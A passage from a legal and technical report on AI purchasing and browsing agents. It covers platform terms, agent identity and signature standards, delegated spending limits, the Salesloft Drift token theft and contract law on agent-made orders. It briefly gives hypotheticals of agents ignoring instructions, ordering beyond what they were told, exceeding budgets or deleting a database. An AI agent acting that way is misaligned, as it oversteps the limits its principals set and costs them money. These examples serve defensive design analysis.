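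Amazon's 2025 seller agreement is less severe than Salesforce's terms. The seller indemnifies Amazon against claims about its products and how it offers and sells them, its taxes, its violations of law and its breach of certain formal assurances. The indemnity does not list breaking the agent rules. If a seller's pricing agent offers a $400 pump for $4 and buyers sue Amazon, the seller pays because the claim concerns its offer. If the agent overloads Amazon's systems, Amazon would probably have to sue the seller for breach of contract and prove its loss.

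The cap in that agreement limits only Amazon's liability, and equals the fees the seller paid for the service concerned in the previous six months. For a seller paying $3,000 a month, the cap is $18,000. Amazon's list of the March 2026 changes includes no change to the indemnity or the cap.

### Providers that never signed

An agent provider may never have signed anything with the host. Salesforce tries to solve this by treating access to its APIs "in any capacity" as acceptance of its terms. American courts sometimes enforce terms on that basis, but only if the user knew of them or should have noticed them.

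In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio ran an automated program that queried a database of website owners every day. Each answer came with the database's terms, which Verio admitted it knew. A federal appeals court in New York held Verio to the terms because it kept using the database. But in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a shopper to terms behind a link at the bottom of a web page, because nothing else had drawn attention to them.

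A provider that builds a product from Salesforce's technical documentation looks a lot like Verio. A provider whose browser agent visits thousands of shops has a better argument that it never agreed to any one shop's terms, at least until that shop writes to it. If the software runs on the customer's server with the customer's key, the provider may not be using the API at all, in which case it hasn't accepted the API's terms.

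SAP's policy prohibits "third parties" from getting around its controls, but it cannot bind outsiders just by mentioning them. The host's practical remedy is against its own customer, a remedy the Ninth Circuit left open in Amazon's case. According to ASUG, SAP will not assess whether other companies' products comply and leaves customers to check with the vendor. Salesforce likewise makes each company responsible for any third parties it uses.

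The customer is responsible to the host for software it did not write and may not be able to inspect. It can recover losses from the provider only if the provider promised to follow the host's rules. One Amazon seller made a similar complaint on the forum, writing that the changes really affected software providers rather than sellers.

In many American states, and in England, a provider that is not a party to a contract can still be liable in tort if it knowingly gets someone to break it. A provider that has read a host's ban and still advertises its agent as a way around it would risk such a claim.

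### Documents that change after signature

Salesforce's revised terms take effect 30 days after it posts them, and using an API after that counts as acceptance. Amazon's seller agreement normally requires 15 days' notice. SellerSprite's *Amazon BSA agent policy 2026* (2026) dates the announcement of the agent rules to February 17, exactly 15 days before they took effect, which left sellers very little time to find out what every supplier's software does. In the EU, Regulation 2019/1150 requires online marketplaces to give at least 15 days' notice, and longer where sellers need time to adapt their systems. The European Commission has proposed repealing the regulation.

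A host cannot always change a contract by updating a web page. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a telephone customer had no duty to keep checking the company's website and was not bound by new terms posted there without notice to him. However, business customers often sign contracts that allow later changes, so the result depends on what they signed.

SAP, for example, describes its API policy as part of the "Documentation" for its products. Hunton's *SAP’s New API Policy Raises New Compliance and Continuity Risks*, written by lawyers who advise technology buyers, asks whether a customer's contract lets SAP treat a policy posted later as binding documentation. The firm advises customers to check how the contract defines "Documentation", how the parties can amend it, and whether it rejects terms posted online. SAP's sample contract ranks an order form, the agreement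 and eight schedules, but does not rank product documentation separately, so the policy would have to become part of the contract through a definition or an updating clause in one of the ranked documents.

DSAG, the German-speaking SAP user group, objected on this point two days after SAP published the policy. It wrote in *New SAP API Policy* (2026) that neither SAP's online catalogue of APIs nor its unspecified "product documentation" was clearly defined as part of the contract, so customers could not tell which uses they had a right to. DSAG demanded that SAP not unilaterally or retroactively change the status of an API or customers' rights to use it. It understood that the policy would at first apply mainly to new customers and contracts, but did not know what would happen when existing customers renewed.

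SAP has since offered reassurances. In its slides, it promises dialogue before any restriction and "no automatic blocks", and its representatives told ASUG's members that SAP was not invalidating anything it had already permitted. When a webinar participant pointed out that the policy was much stricter than the accompanying Q&A, SAP replied that the policy sets the legal framework while the Q&A explains daily practice. That reply tends to support DSAG, because in a dispute SAP could rely on the policy, and the customer would have to show that the more lenient Q&A was a promise.

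DSAG's members may have some protection under German law, which restricts standard terms even between businesses. A clause so unusual that the other side could not have expected it does not become part of the contract, and courts can strike out a clause that unreasonably disadvantages the other side. It is uncertain whether a ban on agents that appears in product documentation would fail either test.

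### Security, or a way to keep competitors out?

SAP has real reasons to control agents. Christof Momm, one of its software architects, told ASUG's members that an agent with too little context works by trial and error and makes many more calls. The load on some products grew so quickly that SAP had to slow down some customers to protect others. He also cited attacks on the software components that companies use to build AI tools. SAP's guidance adds that an agent connected directly to raw business functions has a significant risk of making incorrect transactions.

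Critics suspect that SAP also wants to steer customers toward its own products. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) urges technology chiefs to push back and warns of a "pricing cliff" in 2027. CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI* (2026) is more sympathetic and argues that SAP has targeted a particular kind of AI behaviour rather than AI as such. DSAG thinks the restrictions go further than the technical problem requires.

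DSAG's argument is stronger on the evidence so far. Heavy traffic justifies rate limits, which SAP already imposes under another part of the policy. It does not justify requiring an endorsed route for an agent that checks stock ten times a day but not for an ordinary program that makes a thousand calls. Security is a better reason, because an outsider can manipulate an agent in ways that don't work on a fixed script. But that would justify requirements for identity, narrow permissions and logging, regardless of who supplies the route.

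SAP is also fairly open about its commercial interest. An article that SAP paid VentureBeat to publish argues that agents absorb both the customer's own data and the data model SAP has built over five decades, and that SAP is entitled to protect that model. That may be a fair point about intellectual property, but it has nothing to do with keeping systems stable.

Some of Salesforce's terms are harder to defend as safety measures. Salesforce forbids developers to use its APIs to build a substitute for any of its services, to compare its performance with competitors', or to offer a product whose main stated purpose is moving customers away from Salesforce. It makes an exception for a migration that a particular customer has requested in writing.

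Still, SAP has become more open to outside AI since April. It lets customers use any company's AI through an endorsed route and does not require them to buy SAP's own gateway. *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* (Tredger, 2026) reports that SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, said in October that its agent gateway offered "full interoperability". He also said that customers see no need to build an agent where SAP already provides one. How open SAP really is depends on whether an outside agent can do the same work as SAP's own agent at a similar price.

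Fees may matter more than bans. SAP's MCP gateway comes only with the Enhanced and Premium editions of its integration product, so a customer on a cheaper edition has to upgrade or run and secure its own server. SAP also has a pricing model, Digital Access, under which it charges when outside systems create certain kinds of document. An agent that splits one order into 20 or creates a new order each time it retries could incur these charges much faster than a human buyer. DSAG reports that SAP has promised a "fair-use" model for APIs but had not explained the details as of April. Salesforce forbids using an API as a substitute for a paid licence or for usage credits. A customer should work out the cost per completed task, including failed attempts, before it commits to an outside agent.

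### What EU law may override

SAP's policy states that it does not limit any legal duty SAP has to let customers export data or switch providers. The most important such law in the EU is the Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025. ConductAtlas' *Customer Agreements Framework* notes that the Act gave Salesforce's EU customers enforceable rights over data that Salesforce holds.

The Act covers business software that a provider runs as an online service. A customer can leave with no more than two months' notice and take its data, and the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching. They must also offer free, open interfaces to customers and to the new provider. Similar duties apply when a customer uses two services side by side, but the provider may then pass on the cost of transferring data.

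A host therefore cannot use a ban on "large-scale extraction" to stop a European customer from moving its records elsewhere. It is much less clear that the Act helps an agent place orders. The Act is about moving data and making services work together, and nothing in it plainly gives software a right to carry out transactions, though a customer could argue that its agent is a second service running alongside the first and needs the open interface to work with it. A provider can also withhold data about its service's internal workings where disclosure would expose trade secrets, which may protect part of SAP's data model.

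Under the Act, if one business imposes an unfair term on another about access to data or liability for breaking data duties, that term is also not binding on the other business. A clause excluding liability for gross negligence is unfair, for example. The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, so a customer should check the current text before relying on any of this.

### A checklist for any host's terms

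1. **Find every document.** List the signed contract, the API terms, the agent policy and any technical guidance that defines an exception. Save a dated copy of each. If the host's system runs on another company's software, ask the host whether that company restricts agents.
2. **Work out which role you have.** The same company may be a customer when it builds an agent for itself and a developer when it sells one.
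3. **Test the definition against your software.** Check whether it includes ordinary scripts, agents that wait for human approval, and agents that work through a browser.
4. **Get exceptions in writing.** If the host allows only "endorsed" or "authorised" routes, ask it to name yours and to say how long the approval lasts.
5. **Find out how the host can stop the agent.** Look for the notice period, any chance to fix a breach, and any right to withhold your money. Then decide how you would place orders the next morning.
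6. **Follow the money in both directions.** Note what you owe the host, what it owes you, and whether each cap protects both sides or only one. Check for liability that applies even when you have broken no rule.
7. **Compare the host's terms with your agent provider's contract.** If you promise the host that the agent will identify itself and stop on request, the provider should promise you the same.
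8. **Check how the terms can change.** Give a named person the job of reading notices, because 15 days can pass before anyone forwards the e-mail.
9. **Price the access.** Include the edition you need, charges per call or document, and the calls an agent wastes when it retries.
10. **Look for law that overrides the terms.** For a European customer, start with the Data Act's rules on export and switching.

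## Identifying the agent and proving who authorised it

When an order for 40,000 bearings arrives, the supplier may want to know which software sent it, which company runs that software, who authorised the software to order, and exactly what that person authorised. A contract may already require the agent to identify itself, but that requirement doesn't prove that the identity it gives is true. The credentials most companies use today prove little about any of these four points.

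| | Which software? | Which company runs it? | Who authorised it? | For what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | A name that any program can copy | Nothing beyond that name | Nothing | Nothing |
| API key | Nothing | Which customer received the key, but not who is using it now | Nothing about the individual | Whatever the key technically permits |
| User's password | Nothing | Nothing | Only that the sender knows the password | Everything the user can do |

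The sender writes the user-agent string, so an impostor can copy another agent's. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that even an honest agent, if built on a common browser, may need to identify itself as that browser so that pages display properly.

Passwords are the worst way to identify an agent, because the supplier's log will record the agent's order as the buyer's own. API keys are better, but *Back to the Future*, a post by staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that a fixed key does not prove identity because anyone who obtains it can use it.

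### The Salesloft Drift theft

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including an AI chat agent called Drift. Many customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts. For each connection, Drift held a token issued under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets a program use part of an account on another service without the account's password.

From August 8 to at least August 18, 2025, thieves used these tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce customers, according to Google's report on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other systems. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on August 20.

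Salesforce's systems accepted the stolen tokens because they were genuine. The chat agent did nothing wrong, and Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The thieves' programs used unfamiliar names, and some of their requests came through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses. A more careful thief could have avoided leaving these clues by copying Drift's usual program name and renting an ordinary server.

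Making tokens expire quickly is not enough protection if thieves also steal refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new tokens when old ones expire. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that the intruders had been in Salesloft's development platform between March and June. A token taken then and valid for an hour would have been useless by August, but the thieves had refresh tokens as well.

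Tying each token to a private key that the sender must also use would have helped more. NIST's staff recommend this, and a standard for it exists, DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession). This protection works only if the company keeps the private key somewhere a thief who finds the tokens cannot reach.

### A signed request, step by step

Meunier of the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare and Major of Google are drafting a standard called Web Bot Auth. It builds on HTTP message signatures, an existing method for signing parts of a web request. The sender computes a signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The private key never leaves the sender, so a leak from the host's logs cannot reveal it.

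Suppose an agent provider runs the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent. The provider publishes its public key in a directory on its own website. When the agent sends a request, the provider's software signs parts of it and adds three headers, which are lines of information at the top of the request. `Signature-Agent` gives the directory's address, `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers, and `Signature` contains the signature itself. The supplier then makes these checks:

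| Field | What it carries | What the host checks |
|---|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | Where the signer publishes its keys | Fetches the directory or uses a saved copy |
| `keyid` | A fingerprint of the public key | The directory lists that key |
| `@authority` | The name of the site the request is for | It is the host's own site |
| `created` and `expires` | When the signature starts and stops being valid | The current time falls between them |
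| `tag` | The label "web-bot-auth" | The label is present |
| `Signature` | The computed signature | The public key confirms it |

If all of this works, the supplier knows that someone holding one of the provider's published keys signed those fields. The address alone is only a claim until the supplier finds a matching key there.

The fields that the draft requires an agent to sign do not include the contents of an order. A signature that covers only the site's name is valid for any request to that site until it expires, which is about three hours in the draft's sample request. Someone who copied the signature from a stock enquiry could attach it to an order for 40,000 bearings. Meunier and Major left the contents out because most automated traffic only reads pages, and signing contents would slow some agents down. A supplier taking orders should therefore insist on a signature that also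 covers a digest of the order, a short code that changes if anyone alters the quantity. It should also ask for a one-time number, so that nobody can send the same order twice.

Web Bot Auth identifies a web address and, in its standard form, the domain behind it. That domain will often belong to the agent provider rather than the manufacturer. The Web Bot Auth draft expressly leaves out who authorised the request and for what.

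### Delegation tokens

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to supply this missing information. Their scheme extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons. For a buyer at the manufacturer it would work like this:

1. The buyer logs in to an identity provider, which issues a **user ID token** with information about who the buyer is.
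2. The buyer registers the agent with the same provider. The agent gets an **agent-ID token** with a unique identifier and, if useful, details of its capabilities and known limitations.
3. The buyer signs a **delegation token**. It refers to the other two tokens and contains the limits on what the agent may do, an expiry time and a way to check whether the buyer has cancelled it. It can also state the agent's goal and tell the host where to send logs.
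4. The agent shows the tokens to the supplier. The supplier confirms that the user and agent tokens are valid, that the buyer signed the delegation, that it is still in force, and that the order is within its limits.

Limits on what an agent may do are the difficult part, because a computer can easily enforce "may use the bearings catalogue but not the payroll database" but not "order only what we need". South and colleagues recommend using precise, machine-readable rules to control which resources an agent can reach, and treating instructions in ordinary language as guidance. An AI model can translate a buyer's instructions into such rules for the buyer to approve, though South and colleagues acknowledge that people may miss mistakes in the translation.

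The scheme also doesn't prove spending authority. An identity provider can confirm that a buyer works for the manufacturer, but not that the buyer may spend $40,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent against the same company record that sets spending limits for human staff. Before approving a purchase, the system reserves the amount from the buyer's remaining limit. If a buyer has $50,000 left and two agents each try to spend $30,000 at the same moment, only one succeeds.

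### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies a similar idea to purchases. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds of signed permission, a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for what it may pay. Each has an open version, which sets limits in advance, and a closed version, which covers one purchase.

If the user will not be there to approve the purchase, the process runs as follows:

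1. The user reviews the limits on a screen that ordinary code controls, not an AI model, and signs the open mandates. These include the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows. The payments company Eco lists the possible payment limits, which include a budget, a range of amounts, permitted payees and permitted dates.
2. The shop signs a description of the basket, including the price.
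3. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. Both contain a fingerprint of the shop's description, so nobody can change the basket unnoticed.
4. The company that supplies the means of payment, such as a bank or digital wallet, checks the payment mandate against the user's limits. The shop does the same with the checkout mandate and confirms that the fingerprint matches its own basket.
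5. The shop and its payment processor return receipts.

Suppose a manufacturer needs 20,000 bearings, which cost $1 each, but a sales file loads twice without anyone noticing and the order is for 40,000. The bank rejects the order if the budget is $25,000, but if the budget is $50,000, the order goes through with every signature in place. A company that sets a generous limit to avoid interruptions therefore gives up much of the limit's protection.

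To stop an agent from using one permission for several purchases, AP2 forbids it to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. This is a weak safeguard because it relies on the agent to obey the rule, although AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. *Provable Authority* cites other researchers' proposal to add single-use enforcement to AP2 for this reason. Until that exists, the bank or wallet should keep its own running total. A shop should also check who signed the open mandate, because AP2 allows verifiers to rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own signature.

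AP2's documentation lists the user, the developer, the merchant and several payment companies as parties that could be accountable for a wrong payment. Mandates and receipts give these parties good evidence of what each one approved, but who bears the loss after everyone has made the required checks depends on other rules.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A host cannot tell from a signature whether the instruction was bad, the agent did not follow it, or an outsider took over the agent or its private key. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show whether an agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

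For preventing damage, narrow permissions matter more than proof of identity. A token that did not permit deletion would have saved PocketOS's database. A signature might have shown Railway that the request came from a coding agent, but the database would still have been deleted. A host with time for only one improvement should therefore narrow permissions first.

Signed permissions help after an accident because they record in advance what the agent was allowed to do, before anyone has a reason to misstate it. But they record only the limits that were written into them. Suppose a manager at a manufacturer tells its agent in a chat window to buy 20,000 bearings, but the signed limit is 50,000. If the agent orders more than 20,000 and stays within the signed limit, the supplier's evidence will show a permitted order. The manufacturer would need its own records to show that the agent disobeyed.

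A stolen key can also keep working after its owner discovers the theft, because Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke it. The owner can remove the key from its directory, but hosts may rely on saved copies, which the draft's sample directory lets them keep for a day. An agent provider that discovers a theft should therefore phone its most important hosts as well as update its directory.

### Tying an agent to someone who can answer for it

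If an agent provider signs all its customers' traffic with one key, the supplier cannot tell the pump manufacturer's agent from a competitor's. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance, roughly one session or run of an AI system for one user. The ID would link to information such as test results, past incidents and any agents that created the instance or that it created.

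For example, an agent might start several others to make fraudulent phone calls. If each caller's ID leads back to the original agent, the company running that agent can identify the user. Ordinary API keys don't allow this, because each key works with one service and does not connect an agent's activity across several.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds two elements. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that the law can hold responsible, as a number plate links a car to its owner. With certification, somebody vouches for a particular property of the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much human supervision it has. The paper also warns that certifiers can be unreliable. TrustARC, which issued privacy seals to websites, often failed to carry out the checks it advertised, and a 2009 study found that sites with its seal were less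 trustworthy than sites without it. A host should therefore ask what a certifier tested and whether it accepts any liability for mistakes.

Some scholars want agents to be registered. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a registry design from a workshop of 25 specialists in August. The registry would record which person or company is behind each agent, while hosts would normally see only a pseudonym. A host could ask for more information before a large transfer, and could ask the registry to trace the agent if something went wrong. In Werbach's *Agents, Inc*, owners would register their agents in return for legal protections, including limited liability. These protections would give owners a reason to register, but limited liability could leave an injured host with less money to recover unless the law also required insurance or a deposit.

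Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, would also penalise commercial buyers of advanced AI models who fail to check that a model is registered, much as the law penalises employers who don't check a worker's right to work. If lawmakers extended this idea to agents, hosts would have to turn away unregistered ones. Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper suggests that governments could require IDs only for highly consequential services, such as large financial transactions, while other hosts could admit agents without IDs but limit how many requests they make.

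The narrower approach is better for now. The recipient can't tell from an unsigned request whether it came from a person, a harmless script or an agent in disguise. A general duty to refuse unidentified agents would mostly exclude developers who admit to running one, because dishonest developers would pretend to be human. But every user of the supplier's ordering system already has a contract and a key, so the supplier can require proper identification without waiting for a law.

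Members of Congress have proposed two bills on the subject. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) describes an AI AGENT Act that would create a federal registry of trusted agents and guarantee agents secure access to certain large platforms. Agents would have to show those platforms that they have valid authorisation. An agent certified by a recognised body would be presumed to comply, though an opponent could rebut that presumption, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A House bill from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler would give NIST a year to write standards for identifying agents and whoever is behind them. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies seeking new federal contracts to meet them.

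### Where the standards stand

NIST has not yet issued a standard for identifying agents. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on February 5 and took comments until April 2. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference notice *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions plans for a demonstration project. The centre has summarised those comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. (The page uses "SI", short for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) The centre has yet to publish a draft project description.

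Web Bot Auth is further along but also unfinished. Meunier (2025) announced early drafts in May 2025 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Its working group last updated its draft on September 1, 2026, and that version expires on March 5, 2027 unless replaced. The blog post *web-bot-auth* gives a deadline of April 30, 2026 for submitting the specifications for approval, so the work is evidently late. The same post reports that OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent and that Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and Vercel already check signatures.

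OAuth 2.0 is an established standard that companies can use today. NIST's staff think it can handle many business uses of agents, while methods for consumers' agents are at an earlier stage. A contract signed now should specify the exact version of any draft standard it relies on and who pays for the changes when the final standard differs.

### Privacy, small developers and gatekeeping

Identifying agents creates records, and if one identity provider handles every login, it can see which services a person's agent visits, as South and colleagues acknowledge. Chan and colleagues (2025) add that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers could use IDs to find valuable agents and target them with prompt injection. Pseudonyms reduce the problem, but somebody still holds the list that connects them to real people, and a court, a government or a thief may obtain it.

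Commercial secrecy matters more to the pump manufacturer than personal privacy. It already tells the supplier its name when it orders, but it would not want the supplier to know that its agent can spend another $10,000. AP2 helps because it puts the budget in the payment mandate, which goes to the bank or wallet, and requires the agent to share only the details each party needs. A company using delegation tokens should likewise avoid putting its maximum price where the seller can read it.

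Small developers could lose access to services if hosts accept IDs only from large providers. Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper recognises this risk for people who run their own agents. It points to Let's Encrypt, which automated the creation of the security certificates that websites need, as a model for issuing IDs. Web Bot Auth is also technically easy to adopt, since a developer needs little more than a key and a web address. But a new address has no reputation, and a cautious host may still accept only names it recognises.

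Hosts could also use identification to keep out competitors. Perplexity's dispute with Amazon suggests that an agent provider has little reason to identify its agent honestly if doing so only gets the agent banned. Companies that write the standards may also benefit. Cloudflare, for example, helps to write Web Bot Auth and checks signatures for websites. The draft lets any host check signatures itself, which limits Cloudflare's power over hosts but doesn't help an agent that a host has decided to exclude.

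Warner's bill is the most direct answer, because it combines a duty to show authorisation with a right of access to some large platforms. Without that right, identification mainly helps hosts, which is acceptable when the host is a supplier that wants the order, but much less so when it is a dominant shop that sells a rival agent.

### What to set up for each kind of access

| What the agent does | What the host should require |
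|---|---|
| Reads public pages | A signed request where available, and a limit on the number of requests otherwise |
| Reads customer data or places routine orders | The agent's own short-lived credential, tied to a private key and limited to the task |
| Places large orders | A signed spending limit, a running total, and a signature that covers the order |
| Deletes data or changes payment details | A separate permission for that action, and a person's approval |

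Human approval belongs mainly in the last row. NIST's staff warn that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, and such approvals are weak evidence of what anyone intended. The deploying company should keep the signed permission, the instructions behind it and the agent's log together.

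## Deciding whether the agent's act binds the company that sent it

A pump manufacturer's AI agent orders 40,000 bearings from a supplier, which packs them and expects payment. The manufacturer replies that it needed only 20,000 and that nobody there approved the order. Under American law the missing approval is no defence, because statutes from 1999 and 2000 allow software to make contracts that no person has read. Those statutes contain much less about contracts the software's owner never wanted, so the manufacturer will usually have to rely on the older law of mistake. Its chances depend mainly on how obvious the error was to the supplier.

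### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

The main statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model state law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act applies when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, and a court can infer that agreement from their conduct. It removes obstacles to electronic business, such as rules that require paper, and otherwise leaves ordinary contract law in place.

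Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review. The manufacturer's purchasing agent clearly meets this definition. The official comments call such an agent a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results, because a tool has no will of its own.

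The drafters had in mind software that could do only what its programmers had preset. But they foresaw that AI might one day produce agents able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. They did not say whether a court should then hold the owner to everything such an agent does or start to reduce the owner's responsibility.

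Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters count the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. In one of their examples, which is close to the bearings order, a company's computer is programmed to buy goods when stock information falls within set limits, and it issues a purchase order in the company's name.

The supplier can prove in any manner that the order was the manufacturer's act, including by showing that a security procedure worked. A valid key is evidence, but the Act creates no presumption in the supplier's favour. If a thief sent the order with a stolen key, the manufacturer can bring evidence of that and argue that the order was not its act.

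Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. An agent and a human can also form one. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, for example, enacts this section word for word. According to the drafters, the intention that contract law requires comes from programming and using the machine, so the manufacturer cannot avoid the contract by showing that no employee was thinking about bearings at the time.

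Section 14 establishes only that a contract can exist, and there must still be an offer and an acceptance. A purchase order is normally an offer, which the supplier accepts by promising to ship the goods or by shipping them. Until then, the buyer can usually withdraw it. If the supplier's system accepts orders automatically, the buyer may have only a second to withdraw, though a message acknowledging receipt is not necessarily an acceptance. A company that discovers a wrong order should therefore cancel it immediately, without first settling whether the order is binding.

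### What the Act does about errors

Section 10 contains two special rules for errors in records the parties exchange. The first applies if the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it. Suppose the supplier had promised to ask a named buyer to confirm any order above 25,000 pieces but switched that check off. If the manufacturer followed the procedure and the check would have caught the error, the manufacturer can avoid the order. It loses this protection if the supplier did ask and the manufacturer had set its agent to answer in the buyer's place.

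The supplier might object that the order contained no error, because the agent sent the number it had calculated and the mistake was in the manufacturer's sales file. The drafters count it as an error when a buyer types 1,000 while meaning 100, but it is less clear that they also count it as one when a buyer's software correctly sends a number based on bad data.

The second rule protects an individual who makes an error when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly report the error, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from what they received. The parties cannot contract out of this rule.

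The second rule applies only to an error "made by the individual". Under the official comment, errors by an electronic agent fall under the rule on agreed procedures or, failing that, the general law of mistake. A shopper who types 100 mugs instead of one into a shop's ordering bot may therefore be able to undo the purchase, but probably can't use this rule if their own agent buys 100 mugs by mistake. Stanford Law School's article on transactional agents interprets the rule much more broadly, as letting customers reverse purchases that their own shopping agent gets wrong, and the Future of Privacy Forum takes a similar view. The wording does not support that interpretation, so an agent provider should not promise its customers that they can reverse such purchases under this rule.

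### When the law of mistake undoes an order

Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, a party can escape a contract because of its own mistake only if the mistake concerns a basic assumption behind the contract and makes the deal materially worse for that party, and the party does not bear the risk of the mistake. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable (roughly, grossly unfair).

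If the manufacturer's orders normally range from 15,000 to 45,000 bearings, an order for 40,000 gives the supplier no reason to suspect anything, so the manufacturer will probably have to pay. An order for 4 million should raise suspicion, and a court is unlikely to have much sympathy for a supplier that rushes to accept it.

Even then, the supplier can argue that the manufacturer took the risk by running an agent without review. Stanford Law School asks whether the danger that agents will ignore instructions is so well known that customers accept it just by using them. That argument goes too far, because the law gives relief for typing errors that the other side should have noticed, even though every business knows that clerks mistype orders.

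Many agent errors will look normal to the other party. Proskauer imagines a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and gets 101 two-packs, and another whose agent spends £250 on running shoes despite a $100 limit. The shoe shop sees an ordinary sale at its usual price. The user will probably have to honour the contract and try to recover the money from the agent provider, whose terms may well exclude such claims.

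German law offers a different compromise. A party that expressed something it did not mean can withdraw if it acts promptly, but it must generally compensate the other side for what it spent relying on the deal. In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let an online shop undo the sale of a laptop for €245 because a software fault had changed the €2,650 price an employee had entered. This rule may not help with the bearings, since German law usually gives no right to withdraw to a party that said what it meant but miscalculated what it needed.

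### Federal law and Virginia's exception

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly says that a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define what makes an action attributable. TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, reports that a Senate committee considering an earlier bill left this to existing common law.

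In states that have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, that act generally applies instead of E-SIGN. E-SIGN matters more in New York, whose statute on electronic signatures does not mention electronic agents. As Proskauer notes, New York courts have treated that statute as consistent with E-SIGN, so a court there could apply the federal rule on electronic agents.

Under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000), two electronic agents form a contract when their operations indicate acceptance, but courts have an additional power to grant "appropriate relief" if those operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like". The section does not require the other side to have known about the malfunction. However, it is part of a statute on computer information, such as software licences and access to databases. It might therefore help if the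 manufacturer's agent bought the wrong database subscription, but it would not apply to a purchase of bearings.

### Which terms did the agent accept?

Companies that agree they have a contract may still disagree about its terms, which Section 14 leaves to other law. *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that places a routine order through an API after the supplier has changed its limit on liability, when no one at the buyer has seen the new clause.

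Patel asks which act counted as acceptance. It could be the buyer's original instruction, a standing setting, the agent's click or the payment. The answer matters because the terms may have changed between the instruction and the order. The more freedom the agent has to choose suppliers and products, the harder it is to say that the company agreed to the particular terms that came with the agent's choice.

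Patel also thinks that buyers may have a better argument than usual that such terms are unconscionable, because the buyers were not present when the terms appeared. This argument is more convincing for a consumer than for a manufacturer that deliberately designed its ordering process so that nobody would see the terms. A business is safer having people sign a master agreement that overrides anything shown to the agent. Patel recommends keeping a dated copy of the exact terms in force at each transaction, which is sensible even with a master agreement.

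### The United Nations texts

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws that countries can enact. Its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce treats a message as the sender's own if a system the sender had programmed to operate automatically sent it. It also generally lets a recipient rely on a message after properly applying a check the sender had agreed to, even if an unauthorised person sent the message. This rule is more favourable to a host than section 9 of the American Act, which treats a successful check only as evidence. UNCITRAL's 2005 convention on electronic communications confirmed that automated systems can form contracts without human review, and gave people a limited right to withdraw their own input errors.

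UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The text and its official guide, UNCITRAL (2025), expressly cover non-deterministic systems, which can give different results from the same input. Like the earlier model laws, it has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

Article 7 attributes an automated system's action by the procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, the action is attributed to the person who used the system to take it. The guide's factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. These all suggest that the bearings order belongs to the manufacturer, even if an agent provider's servers sent it. An unexpected result alone does not change this. The manufacturer can still bring any claim it has against the provider under other law.

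Article 8, which countries may leave out, provides some relief. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if both of these conditions hold:

- the party to whom the action belongs could not reasonably have expected it; and
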